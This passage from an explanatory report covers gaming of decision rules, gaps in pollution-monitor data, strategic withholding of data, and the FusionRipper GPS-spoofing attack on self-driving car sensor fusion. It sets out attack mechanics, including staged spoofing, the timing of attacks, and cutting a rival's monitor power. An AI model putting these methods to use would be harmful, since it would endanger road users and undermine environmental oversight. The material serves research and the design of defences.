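In the last part of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The payment was a linear function of at most three phone habits, so that people could read the rule on a small screen. The table shows the weights for income and how many cents a person with a γ of 1 could add to their payment by changing each habit, calculated as β²/c.

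| Input | Cost c | LASSO weight | LASSO β²/c | Robust weight | Robust β²/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | 4.5 | −0.107 | 0.3 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 0 | 0 | −0.121 | 0.3 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.542 | 0.6 |

LASSO gave calls more weight than texts sent, but a participant could change the payment more than five times as much through texts as through calls. The weight on texts sent was negative, so sending fewer would raise the payment. The robust rule cut that weight by almost three quarters and the weight on calls by only 13%. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

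A person with a γ of 1 could gain only about 5 cents from the LASSO rule and 1 cent from the robust one, while the average payment was over $3. The model still predicted that disclosure would noticeably increase the error of the LASSO rule for income. Most participants were too similar in gaming ability to produce that increase, so the prediction must depend on a few people whose ability was many times higher.

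### The effect of disclosing the rule

The researchers randomly assigned participants either the LASSO rule or the robust rule, and also randomised whether they saw how the rule worked. Those who didn't were told only the target and the reward. The others saw the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders. One formula started from 200 shillings, took off 1 for every 10 texts sent and another 1 for every 10 evening texts, and added 5 for every 10 calls made.

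Among people who had to guess the rule, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded. Among those who could see it, the share was 75.4%, although most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

Björkegren and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each payment with what the participant should have earned given their real characteristic. The table shows the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared error) across all targets, with standard errors in brackets.

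| | LASSO | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule hidden | 3.78 (0.08) | 3.71 (0.07) |
| Rule disclosed | 4.64 (0.17) | 4.13 (0.13) |

Disclosing the LASSO rule increased its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). The paper reports a 9.3% increase for the robust rule (standard error 4.2 points) and concludes that the robust rule reduces the increase in error from disclosure by 59% (standard error 18.7 points). The 9.3% compares the disclosed robust rule with the hidden LASSO rule, which is the right comparison for an owner who now uses a hidden LASSO rule and is considering both switching to the robust rule and disclosing it. Compared with its own hidden version, the disclosed robust rule's error was about 11% higher.

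An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), described the method as stable under manipulation even when the owner fully discloses the rule. The newer title is more accurate. An owner who could keep a rule secret indefinitely would still get better decisions that way, but the man with the 30 SIM cards shows why a lender can't count on secrecy.

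With both rules disclosed, the robust rule's error was 51 cents lower, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). Its error was also lower when the researchers left out participants who had earlier been paid to change the same habits. For income alone, with fewer than 100 observations for each disclosed rule, the difference was 19 cents and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

The size of the overall gain probably doesn't carry over to other targets. Björkegren and colleagues chose targets partly because the two rules differed enough on them, a criterion they added after registering their study plan. They acknowledge that this favours targets sensitive to manipulation. Some targets were also phone habits themselves, such as how many texts the person had sent in their first week, which people can change very easily.

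The phone data predicted income and intelligence poorly, explaining less than 3% of the variation in each. For intelligence, the right payment was $10 for people who scored above the median on a reasoning test and nothing for the rest. Paying everyone $5 without using the phone data would give an error of about $5.00, and the fitted LASSO rule was expected to have an error of $4.97 even without manipulation.

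### Dropping the cheap inputs instead

An owner could skip the modelling and exclude whatever is easy to change. Björkegren and colleagues used their estimated model to predict how well this would work. They also tried a robust rule based on guesses about how hard each behaviour is to manipulate, taken from a survey of 13 experts and 158 online workers. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. The table gives the predicted error in dollars after disclosure, using slightly refitted versions of the rules.

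| Rule | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO, all inputs | 3.876 | 4.988 |
| LASSO, only the costlier half of the inputs | 3.602 | 4.991 |
| Robust rule with guessed costs | 3.644 | 4.989 |
| Robust rule with measured costs | 3.591 | 4.975 |

For predicting income, dropping the half of the inputs that are easiest to manipulate achieves 96% of the full method's improvement over LASSO, and using guesses about how hard each input is to manipulate achieves about 80%. For predicting intelligence, neither shortcut improves on LASSO, but the full method barely does either. Most of the benefit seems to come from not relying on text messages, which a system's owner could do without months of experiments. The full method helps more when an easily manipulated input is also a good predictor, because it can keep some of that input's information instead of discarding all of it.

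These figures are predictions, and the model doesn't reliably estimate the size of the damage. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed LASSO rules across all targets, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules, $4.02, was much closer to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding weights that encourage manipulation, and that an owner may not need precise cost estimates to do this.

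### Larger stakes and other kinds of rule

The experiment tested linear rules with at most three inputs. Commercial lenders can use far more inputs and combine them nonlinearly, so the gain from moving one input may depend on the values of the others. In that case, β²/c describes only small changes around a person's current position. The researchers also assumed that changing one habit doesn't make another easier or harder to change, because most of their estimates of these effects were too imprecise to use. But some habits do move together. Participants who earned money for missed incoming calls also sent more texts, perhaps to ask people to ring them.

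The payments were similar to a typical Kenyan digital loan of the time, about $5. Larger sums could lead people to look for methods that nobody would bother with for $10 a week. One of the online workers in the survey suggested calling a friend and leaving the line open all day. The cost then hardly rises with each extra minute, so the assumption behind β/c fails. The quadratic cost also describes one person with one phone, while someone with 30 SIM cards can make a small, low-cost change on each.

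An owner has to measure the costs before using them and keep them up to date, because the price of a text may fall or someone may write a program that sends texts automatically. Lenders also often see an applicant only once, while the experiment followed people for weeks. Björkegren and colleagues re-estimated the costs using a single random week per person and got nearly the same values on average over many repetitions. But the estimated effect of technical skill varied widely between repetitions, and a real lender would have only one set of data.

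The model also includes only the cost of changing an input. Participants could instead have kept their data from reaching the server, but the researchers left out any week in which someone uploaded nothing, so the results don't show how either rule would perform when someone withholds an input.

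## Pollution monitors switched off and data withheld: what a system assumes when a reading is missing

A measurement failure is a reading that is absent, frozen or known to be unusable, whether by accident or because someone caused it. The jam in the wetland gauge was hard to notice because the gauge kept sending a number. When a reading is plainly absent, the system's designer has to decide how to handle the gap, and every choice implies an assumption about the missing value. Anyone who knows that assumption and can switch off the sensor may benefit without reporting a false number.

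Suppose a regulator limits average pollution over ten days to 12 units. The air is at 10 on eight of the days and at 30 on the other two, so the average is 14 and the area exceeds the limit. If the monitor is off on the two bad days, the remaining readings average 10. The regulator still has 80% of the readings, so if the rules require only 75%, the area passes.

### The American rule on missing readings

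In the United States, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on air pollution, and state and local governments run the monitors used to check whether those limits are met. When pollution in a county exceeds a limit, the state has to write a plan for bringing the county back within it, and new factories there must use the cleanest technology whatever it costs.

J. J. Keller's *Appendix N to Part 50* (2025) reprints the EPA's rule for fine particles. A year of data counts as complete if the monitor delivered at least 75% of its scheduled readings in every quarter. A monitor that samples daily can therefore miss 22 days of a 90-day quarter, and the EPA averages the remaining readings. Likewise, a daily value needs only 18 of its 24 hourly readings.

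The limit on short episodes uses the 98th percentile of each year's daily readings, averaged over three years. With daily sampling, the 98th percentile is about the eighth-highest reading of the year. If the seven worst days are missing, it drops to what would have been the fifteenth-highest reading.

When fewer than 75% of readings are available, the rule makes it easier to prove a breach than to prove compliance. Eleven readings in each quarter are enough to show that an area exceeds the annual limit. If an area has 50% to 75% of its readings, the EPA tests for compliance by filling each gap with the highest value reported for that quarter in any of the three years under review, excluding readings from approved exceptional events such as natural disasters. The area passes if its average is still within the limit.

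This deterrent is weaker than it looks. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, point out that an area with too little data becomes "unclassifiable", which in practice is treated the same as compliance. They also note that an agency in breach can't escape simply by collecting less data. It has to lose the readings that show the breach, because eleven readings can still be enough to establish a violation.

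Some monitors run only every few days, and their operators may replace a missed reading with one taken exactly a week later, when the dirty air may have gone. This rule was already in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010).

### Monitors that stop when bad air is coming

Mu, Rubin and Zou began with a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City, New Jersey. From 9 September 2013, two of the three lanes leading from nearby Fort Lee to the George Washington Bridge were closed for five days in an act of political revenge. The monitor recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap in about ten years of operation. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The gap began three days before the lanes closed, so anyone who switched the monitor off because of the resulting traffic jams must have known about the closure in advance.

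One incident isn't conclusive, so the researchers looked for a pattern. Local agencies issue public alerts, often a day ahead, when their own forecasts show unhealthy air. In many states the same agency makes the forecasts and runs the monitors, so its alerts show when the people running the monitors expected unhealthy air.

For each alert, Mu and colleagues compared the share of scheduled readings the monitor delivered within three days of the alert with the share it delivered 11 to 30 days before or after. The Jersey City monitor normally delivered 88%. Within three days of 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, that share was 10 percentage points lower, and on the alert day and the day before it was 28.6 points lower. The larger drop amounts to only about six extra missing readings per 21 days. To see whether chance could explain the drop, they repeated the comparison 5,000 times with 21 random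 dates in place of the alerts. Only 1.4% of these trials gave a difference as large as the real one.

They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors for six pollutants in 167 counties, using daily records from 2004 to 2015. They flagged 159 monitors with a p-value below 0.05, compared with about 68 expected by chance. A monitor could also be flagged for delivering significantly more readings around alerts, but the excess came from monitors that delivered fewer. After a standard correction for running so many tests, about 70 monitors remained.

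| Metropolitan area | Monitors tested | Flagged | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 86 | 23 | 4.3 |
| Houston | 49 | 12 | 2.5 |
| Hanford-Corcoran, California | 9 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Los Angeles | 72 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Philadelphia | 51 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Chicago | 29 | 1 | 1.5 |

Mu and colleagues identify 14 metropolitan areas that together have about 60% of the flagged monitors. They chose these areas by the number of flagged monitors rather than the rate, so the list includes Los Angeles, where the result is about what chance would produce. The results for Phoenix, Houston and Hanford-Corcoran are much harder to attribute to chance.

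Overall, 11.7% of monitors were flagged. Monitors in counties that had breached a federal limit were 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged, as one would expect if agencies were trying to avoid penalties.

The researchers also estimated the missing fine-particle readings from other monitors within 20 miles, giving more weight to closer ones. For the flagged monitors, the missing days were dirtier than the recorded days. About 2.7% of the missing days, or 0.8 days per monitor per year, would have exceeded 35 micrograms per cubic metre, the level of the daily limit. For the other monitors, missing and recorded days looked the same. A second set of estimates, based on satellite data and atmospheric models, gave almost identical results.

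### Innocent explanations

When Mu and colleagues took their findings to the EPA, officials suggested that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for the coming pollution. This could explain gaps in the days before an alert, but it is less convincing for gaps on the alert day itself, when a monitor already serviced should have been running.

The researchers also tested whether bad weather could be causing both pollution and breakdowns. They trained several machine-learning models to predict missing readings from the weather, and none did better than always predicting that the reading would be there. The EPA certifies its fine-particle monitors to measure at least 200 micrograms per cubic metre, and over 99% of the daily readings in the study were below 100, so dirty air alone shouldn't overwhelm them.

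Seasonal shutdowns better explain the carbon monoxide results. Many agencies measure the gas for only part of the year, and Mu and colleagues think the end of the season produced much of the apparent drop among carbon monoxide monitors. The geographical clusters are also hard to interpret because monitors in the same city share alert dates, so a single badly timed power cut or staff shortage could put several of them on the list.

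There is therefore good evidence that some monitors miss dirty days more often than clean ones, but weaker evidence that anyone intended this. Gaps that fall on dirty days make average pollution look lower than it is, even if every gap has an innocent cause.

### What to put in the gap

A regulator can ignore a missing reading, fill in an average, assume the worst or treat the absence as evidence. The table applies these treatments to the ten-day example, where the limit is 12 and the two missing readings were really 30.

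| Treatment | Value for each missing day | Ten-day average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the gap | none | 10 | passes |
| Fill in the average of the other eight days | 10 | 10 | passes |
| Fill in the true long-run average | 14 | 10.8 | passes |
| Assume the worst value on record | 30 | 14 | fails |
| Treat absence as evidence (half the gaps deliberate) | 22 | 12.4 | fails |

Filling in the average of the remaining days gives the same result as ignoring the gap, but makes the record look complete. Both treatments assume that the missing days were like the others. *Corporate Omissions* (2026), a study of companies that don't report their carbon emissions, notes that most empirical work similarly fills in the missing figures using methods that make an unstated assumption about why they are missing.

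Assuming that unmonitored days resemble monitored ones can be wrong even when every scheduled reading is present. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study places where monitors run only one day in six. The air was significantly worse on the days in between, because polluters cut back on the monitored days. Estimating the other five days from the monitored one would therefore understate pollution, even though nobody had tampered with a monitor.

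A system that treats absence as evidence uses the fact that a reading is missing to estimate its value. In the table, the regulator assumes that half of all gaps are deliberate and hide a reading of 30, and that the rest fall on ordinary days, when the average reading is 14. The estimate is therefore 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 14 = 22. The verdict depends on the regulator's guess about how many gaps are deliberate. If the guess is a quarter instead of half, the estimate is 18, the ten-day average is 11.6, and the area passes.

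Readings from nearby monitors can be used instead of this guess, because they show what the air was like that day. On days when the flagged monitors were working, estimates from their neighbours explained 81% of the variation in the actual readings. But neighbours were available for only 39% of all missing readings, and since the flagged monitors cluster, an agency that switches off one monitor may switch off its neighbour too. Mu and colleagues suggest using such estimates to trigger an investigation, which seems sensible given these limits.

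A system that assumes the worst when a reading is missing doesn't have to guess the operator's motives, but someone has to define "the worst". If it means the highest value on record, and the operator has skipped readings on every bad day so far, that value is 10 and the area still passes. A fixed value, such as the highest the instrument can measure, would close this loophole but penalize ordinary breakdowns much more harshly.

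Under US regulations in the eCFR, if a power plant's sulphur dioxide monitor has been available between 80% and 90% of the time, each missing hour is filled with the highest value from the previous 720 hours of valid readings. Plants with better availability get milder substitutes. Plants need tradable allowances for what they emit, so a high substitute costs them money. Mu and colleagues report that people credit this strictness for the programme's near-perfect compliance, but plants must also measure their emissions continuously in real time, which may explain some of it.

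### Why assuming the worst makes people disclose

Suppose a company's pollution reading is 10, 20 or 30, where lower is better, and the regulator counts a missing reading as 30. A company with 10 or 20 does better by reporting its reading, while one with 30 is treated the same either way. Only companies with 30 can withhold their readings without doing worse, so the regulator's harsh assumption turns out to be accurate.

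The regulator may not need to start with the harsh assumption. If the three readings are equally common and the regulator counts silence as the average, 20, companies with a 10 will report. The remaining silent companies average 25, and once the regulator counts silence as 25, those with a 20 will report too. Only companies with a 30 then stay silent, so the regulator can count silence as 30. Economists call this process unravelling.

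It depends on every company having a reading and being able to report it at no cost. Suppose instead that a random 10% of companies have no reading because their equipment failed, while those with a 30 hide it. They make up another 30% of companies. The average among silent companies is

(10 × 20 + 30 × 30) / 40 = 27.5.

A regulator who uses this figure overcharges companies with broken equipment by 7.5 on average and undercharges each company hiding a 30 by 2.5. The errors cancel out across the whole group, but the companies with broken equipment pay for the ones that hide. Assuming the worst would remove the gain from hiding, but it would also charge companies with broken equipment 10 above their average.

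### Switching off a rival's sensor

Outsiders can also exploit a harsh rule. A factory whose readings are all 10 is within a limit of 12 on its ten-day average. If a competitor cuts the power to its monitor for two of those days, and the regulator counts each missing day at every factory as 30, the average rises to 14. The factory is then in breach, although its air was clean throughout. If the regulator ignored missing days, the average would stay at 10.

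Ignoring gaps rewards an operator who switches off its own monitor on high-pollution days, whereas assuming the worst lets a rival gain by switching off that monitor on any day. A self-driving car that stops whenever something covers its camera has the second weakness, because a passer-by can stop it by covering the camera.

The rival only needs to reach a power cable or a data connection, which may be much easier than falsifying a plausible number. It doesn't need to know what the sensor would have read or how the program works. The test that Mu and colleagues used wouldn't catch this, because the rival has no reason to wait for a pollution alert.

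A regulator could excuse gaps that outsiders cause, but operators would then have a reason to stage a break-in. Investigating each gap is safer but costs more. A second sensor avoids some of the difficulty, and the federal rule for fine particles already fills gaps in the main monitor's record with readings from another monitor at the same site, where there is one. But if both monitors share a power supply, cutting it disables both.

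The second sensor should also be controlled by a different party from the first, and that party's independence can be hard to maintain. China transferred its pollution monitoring stations from local governments to private firms that the central government chose. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that the local governments then bought significantly more from the firms that monitored them. According to the paper's slides, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6% after such purchases, while satellite measurements showed no change.

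### Applicants who can leave things out

Lenders and colleges face the same problem with applicants. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2020) study applicants who can't falsify an input but can leave it out. The applicants know the decision rule and choose what to withhold to get the best chance of acceptance. The rule's designer has records of past cases in which nobody withheld data strategically, though some inputs are missing for ordinary reasons.

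If the designer rejected every incomplete application, people would report all the data they have, but those who really don't have some of the data would be rejected too. American colleges, for example, accept either of two admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. An applicant who reports only a high ACT score may have taken only that test, or may be hiding a low SAT score.

In Krishnaswamy and colleagues' example, each score is either high or low. The college would like to accept applicants who took only the ACT and scored high, and to reject those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score. It can't do both, because the second group would hide their SAT scores and look like the first. With the numbers in the example, the college makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting both groups. Applicants who took only the ACT and did well are rejected because others could hide a low SAT score.

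A rule is called truthful if an applicant can never do better by leaving something out. A designer loses nothing by considering only truthful rules, because any other rule can be replaced by a program that takes the full application, works out which inputs the applicant would have done best to hide, and gives the decision that hiding them would have produced.

Every truthful rule consists of one or more smaller rules, each of which requires a certain set of inputs and rejects any applicant who lacks one of them. An applicant succeeds if any of the smaller rules accepts them, so leaving out an input can only reduce the number of smaller rules that could accept them.

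Krishnaswamy and colleagues give three ways to find such a rule:

- MINCUT lists the combinations of inputs in the past data and chooses which to accept so as to make the fewest mistakes. If it accepts a combination, it must also accept anyone who could produce that combination by hiding something. It is optimal when the designer knows exactly how common each kind of applicant is, but it fits the data too closely when there are many inputs.
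- Hill-climbing trains several smaller rules on different sets of inputs. It repeatedly retrains each one on the cases that all the others reject, until the number of mistakes stops falling.
- Incentive-compatible logistic regression gives every input a value of zero or more, forbids negative weights and counts a missing input as zero. Leaving something out can therefore never raise the score.

The last method assumes the worst about each missing input. The invented lender scores applicants by 0.9A + 0.1B and requires 50 points, so an applicant with A = 50 and B = 40 scores 49 and fails. If the lender fills in a missing B with an average of 50, the applicant can withhold B and pass with 45 + 5 = 50. Withholding B has the same effect as raising it by ten points, without any effort. If the lender instead counts a missing B as zero, withholding it lowers the applicant's score to 45, so the applicant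 has no reason to do so.

When a higher value of an input is a bad sign, as with unpaid debts, a ban on negative weights would make the method ignore that input. To avoid this, the designer can reverse the scale, or sort the values into ranges and treat each range as a separate input.

### What truthful rules cost

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested their methods on credit records from four countries. They balanced the data so that half the applicants deserved credit, which means random guessing would be 50% accurate, and deleted 20% of the values at random to represent innocent gaps. They compared their methods with two ordinary ones. One fills each gap with the average or most common value, and the other ignores gaps by using a separate model for each combination of available inputs. The table shows accuracy in per cent with four inputs per applicant.

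| Data | Ignore gaps: honest / strategic | Fill in average: honest / strategic | Hill-climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.8 / 54.5 | 79.6 / 79.1 | 79.2 |
| Germany | 63.1 / 50.8 | 66.3 / 58.0 | 63.9 |
| Poland | 67.0 / 51.1 | 71.4 / 66.0 | 65.9 |
| Taiwan | 66.5 / 59.0 | 67.0 / 61.8 | 64.8 |

Ignoring gaps did worst once applicants began to withhold data, because it let them choose among many models, and one was often lenient. Filling in the average did surprisingly well in Australia and Poland, where the filled-in values happened to count against the applicant, so few people gained by withholding. A designer who fills in averages could check whether they count against the applicant before adopting a more complicated method.

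When applicants were honest, hill-climbing was less accurate than filling in averages, by between 0.4 percentage points in Australia and 5.5 in Poland. With all the available inputs, sorted into ranges, the truthful version of logistic regression lost 1 point or less in three countries and 3 points in Taiwan. On the same data, the accuracy of filling in averages fell to about 50% in Poland and Taiwan when applicants withheld information strategically. A truthful rule loses little accuracy compared with that drop, but an owner whose applicants rarely withhold anything would accept the loss for little benefit.

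The applicants in these tests were simulated and always hid whatever helped them most. Real people would make mistakes, as the Kenyan participants did when they had to guess the rule. The tests also deleted data at random, which spreads innocent gaps evenly across applicants. In practice, these gaps may be concentrated among particular people, such as immigrants with no credit history, an example Krishnaswamy and colleagues give. The researchers consider some harm to such people inevitable, since a rule that accepted someone with no data at all would have to accept everyone.

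### Secrecy, abstention and past data

An owner may not avoid these problems by hiding from applicants how the system treats a missing input. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, and finds that hiding the rule can then lead to worse decisions than publishing it. The result concerns altered inputs in general, but withholding fits the same framework. A 2025 survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, describes models that limit how each person can change their true data, including models where people can only delete items.

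A system could also decline to decide. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) analyses a classifier that may abstain when people can change what it observes about them but not what they really are. The analysis uses a single input and a simple threshold, and doesn't deal directly with missing data. For a lender, abstaining could mean asking for the missing document or sending the case to a member of staff. This would help people whose data is missing for innocent reasons, provided someone can establish why it is missing. It would also let an outsider who can cause gaps create a lot of work for the lender.

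All three methods from Krishnaswamy and colleagues rely on honest past records. A lender that has filled in averages for years may not have any, because its earlier applicants had the same reason to withhold. In its records, people with a missing B would repay less often than people who really had no B, and a model trained on those records would penalise the second group for the behaviour of the first. Krishnaswamy and colleagues leave open how to train a truthful rule on such data.

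## Self-driving cars: when one sensor takes over from the others

A self-driving car keeps using all its position sensors but gives less weight to any whose readings seem less accurate at that moment. This is more gradual than a lender's rule of counting every missing input as zero. Adjusting the weights makes sense when rain blurs a laser scan, for example, but it also means that a sensor with a small weight can start to decide where the car goes just because another sensor has got worse.

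### Weights that follow estimated errors

A self-driving car must locate itself on the map to within centimetres to stay in its lane. Most designs combine three sources of position data, a technique called sensor fusion. A satellite receiver calculates its position from the signals of GPS or a similar system, but buildings can reflect the signals and cause errors. A laser scanner, or LiDAR, measures the surroundings, and software matches the scan to a stored map. This is very accurate, but less so in rain or fog or when the map is out of date. Motion sensors measure acceleration and turning, and the car uses these measurements to calculate how far it has moved since its last known position, but small errors add up over time.

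If the sensors' errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to one over the square of each sensor's typical error. In an invented example, a laser scanner has a typical error of 1 metre and a satellite receiver has one of 3 metres, so their weights are in the ratio 1 to 1/9, or 0.9 and 0.1. If rain then raises the laser's estimated error to 10 metres while the receiver's stays at 3, the ratio becomes 1/100 to 1/9, and the receiver's weight rises to about 0.92. A false satellite position 1 metre to the left would move the combined estimate by 10 centimetres before the rain and by about 92 centimetres during it.

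In practice the car updates its estimate many times a second. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, looked at 18 recent conference papers on fusion for locating vehicles and robots and found that 14 used a method called a Kalman filter. The filter keeps a running estimate x of the position, which it moves forward using the motion sensors. It then corrects x with each new reading z:

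new x = x + K(z − x), where K = P/(P + R).

The software estimates both P, the squared error of the running estimate, and R, the squared error of the reading. (A real filter tracks speed and direction as well as position.) If the running estimate comes from the laser and has an error of 1, a satellite reading with an error of 3 gets a K of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If the running estimate's error is 10, K is 100/(100 + 9), or about 0.92. These are the same weights as before.

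The filter also discards readings too far from its estimate, a form of the residual check used on power grids. A common version accepts a reading only if it differs from the estimate by at most 1.96 × √(P + R). When P is large, the filter accepts bigger differences and gives them more weight.

| | Estimate's error is 1 m | Estimate's error is 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a satellite reading | 0.1 | 0.92 |
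| Largest difference the filter accepts | 6.2 m | 20.5 m |
| Largest shift from one reading | 0.6 m | 18.8 m |

The weight grows ninefold, but the largest possible shift grows thirtyfold.

The same check can then reject correct readings from the laser. After accepting the satellite reading, the filter lowers its estimated position error from 10 metres to 2.9. If the rain stops and the laser's error returns to 1 metre, the filter will discard any laser reading more than 6 metres from its estimated position. One false satellite reading may already have moved that estimate by 18 metres, so the filter would discard the laser's correct reading as an outlier.

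### The FusionRipper attack

Shen and colleagues found that one sensor could take over from the others in Baidu Apollo, a driving system that was already running robotaxis in China. They called this the take-over effect and built an attack, FusionRipper, that exploits it. Their study was the first to examine whether sensor fusion protects self-driving cars against false satellite signals. Researchers had generally expected that it would, because the position doesn't depend on the satellite reading alone.

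That expectation was mostly right. The researchers searched for the most damaging false satellite positions in each ten-second stretch of a four-minute drive recorded in Sunnyvale, California. On a local road, a car has to move 0.895 metres sideways to leave the road and 2.405 metres to enter the oncoming lane. In 76% of the stretches, the worst attack they found moved the car's estimated position less than 0.895 metres. The first false reading shifted it by 6 centimetres at most, and the laser, which gave readings five times as often, soon corrected the error. On a simulated drive without sensor noise, the largest shift was under 8 centimetres.

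In 14% of the stretches, however, the estimate moved by more than 2 metres. The error grew exponentially, as it does when the satellite receiver is the only source of position. In the test logs, the filter had begun to reject the laser's positions as outliers.

Take-overs were strongly associated with a large estimated error in the running position at the start (odds ratio about 21) and a large estimated error in the laser's position (about 12). Both conditions arise from ordinary noise and inaccuracies in the matching software, so an outsider can neither see them nor choose when they occur. FusionRipper therefore tests the car with a small false offset and increases it only when the car's movement suggests that the filter is relying on the satellite readings. On the Sunnyvale drive, either stage alone pushed the car off the road in at most 14% of attempts, while the two together succeeded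 in 98%. Random false positions succeeded in under 4%.

The car moves in the opposite direction to the position error. If the filter places it too far right, the steering corrects to the left, and the car leaves its lane while its estimated position returns to the centre. In Apollo and similar systems, the obstacle-detection software doesn't check whether the car is in its lane.

The satellite reading was low-valued in all three senses. The car gave it little weight while the laser worked well, it added little to the laser's more accurate position estimate, and it was unprotected because civilian GPS signals carried no proof of who had sent them.

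### How far the success rates carry

Shen and colleagues tested FusionRipper on six recorded drives and counted an attempt as successful if the estimated position moved far enough sideways. When attacks could last up to two minutes, at least 97% of off-road attempts and 91.3% of wrong-way attempts succeeded on every drive, taking less than 35 seconds on average.

These rates come from the best settings for each drive, which the researchers found by trying every combination. In a test closer to what a real attacker would face, they chose the settings on four drives and tested them on a fifth, and the rates fell to 84.2% and 80.7%.

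The study also assumed that the attacker could follow the car, track its position almost to the centimetre and control what the car's receiver reported without making the signal look less reliable. Nobody transmitted a false signal or attacked a real car, partly for legal reasons. In two simulations that ran all of Apollo's software, the car hit a road barrier in one and a stop sign in the other.

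Five of the drives lacked the map that the laser software needs, so the researchers gave the filter the car's true position as the laser reading, with a typical estimated error. Correct readings from the laser, the better sensor, should have made the attack harder, but it still moved the filter's estimate away from the true position.

Apollo's filter was the only one built for commercial self-driving cars that the researchers could obtain, so the study can't establish whether Waymo or other companies had the same weakness. In principle, any company that used the standard design would have had it. FusionRipper also defeated two filters designed for robots in general, but these were so unstable that random false positions usually defeated them too.

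### Attacks since 2020

Shen and colleagues found no significant link between take-overs and the car's motion. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *The Ghost Navigator*. They simulated drives without sensor noise and found that their filter's weight on the satellite position rose as the car accelerated. At higher speeds, the readings also provided less information about the car's exact position. They then designed an attack that starts when the car is accelerating or cruising, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a noisy period.

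| Test | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| FusionRipper, settings chosen on other drives | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| FusionRipper, Sunnyvale drive, tripled signal errors | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| FusionRipper, repeated by Zhang and colleagues | 59.5% | 45.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack, same test | 82.0% | 73.5% |

The new attack was also more predictable. It took an average of 16.6 seconds to push the car off the road, with a standard deviation of 3.6 seconds. FusionRipper took an average of 20.2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 12.3 seconds. But the comparison used a single set of recorded data, on which the new attack always began in one of six suitable phases while FusionRipper began at random points. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that timing matters than of any particular success rate.

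Zhang and colleagues also tried their attack on a real vehicle running Apollo, on a closed road at 1 to 4 metres per second. The vehicle hit obstacles at the side of the road. The researchers inserted the false positions in software instead of broadcasting them, and they report no success rate for these runs. The experiment shows that the steering doesn't cancel the error at low speed, but it did not test how a car would behave at traffic speeds or how hard it would be to deceive its receiver by radio.

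Attackers can also target the stronger sensor. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) describes practical attacks on laser-based positioning, and *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) adds one meant to work in any surroundings. An attacker who could disturb the laser might not have to wait for rain or noise to shift the weights between sensors. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, finds that fusion makes cars more robust when only one sensor is under attack, but notes that attackers who adapt to the fusion method can bias the combined result.

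### A traffic cone on the bonnet

A car that stops whenever something seems wrong is harder to hijack but much easier to immobilise. In July 2023 members of Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco protest group, put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars operated by Waymo and Cruise. KQED describes one car that sat motionless in the street as its side lights began to flash orange. The group was campaigning against the expansion of robotaxi services, according to *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023), and posted a video of the method on TikTok. LAist reports that members avoided bus routes and cars with passengers.

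The local news site Mission Local (2023) says the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency, while LAist reports that the cone confuses the car's sensors. Neither company answered KQED's questions about the cause. Either way, the protesters needed no radio equipment or knowledge of the car's software, whereas FusionRipper needs a vehicle that can follow the target and measure its position precisely.

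Despite the protests, California's Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let both companies carry passengers at all hours, KQED reports. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then made Cruise halve its fleet after one of the company's cars collided with a fire engine. Neither decision addressed how the cars should respond to a cone.

Robotaxis also stopped when nobody had interfered with them. According to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023), they got stuck in busy junctions and sometimes blocked emergency crews, and San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 60 incidents involving the cars since May 2022.

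### When to carry on and when to stop

Whether the car should stop or continue depends on how much worse it is to drive with a false position than to stop unnecessarily. Suppose a hijacked car on a city street does 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. The car should then stop whenever the chance of a hijacking is above roughly 1 in 1,000. An attacker can easily immobilise a car that follows this rule, because they only have to make a hijacking seem slightly possible.

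Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous too. If a hijacking there is only ten times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, the car should carry on until the chance of a hijacking reaches about 1 in 11. This lets a hijacker do more without triggering a stop. A single threshold for all roads would therefore be too cautious on some or too lax on others.

False alarms also matter, because each one takes a car out of service wherever it is. Waymo told KQED that it had about 100 cars on the road at any time. If a detector raised one false alarm per 1,000 hours of driving, a fleet that size driving day and night would have two or three unnecessary stops a day.

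### Slowing the change of weights

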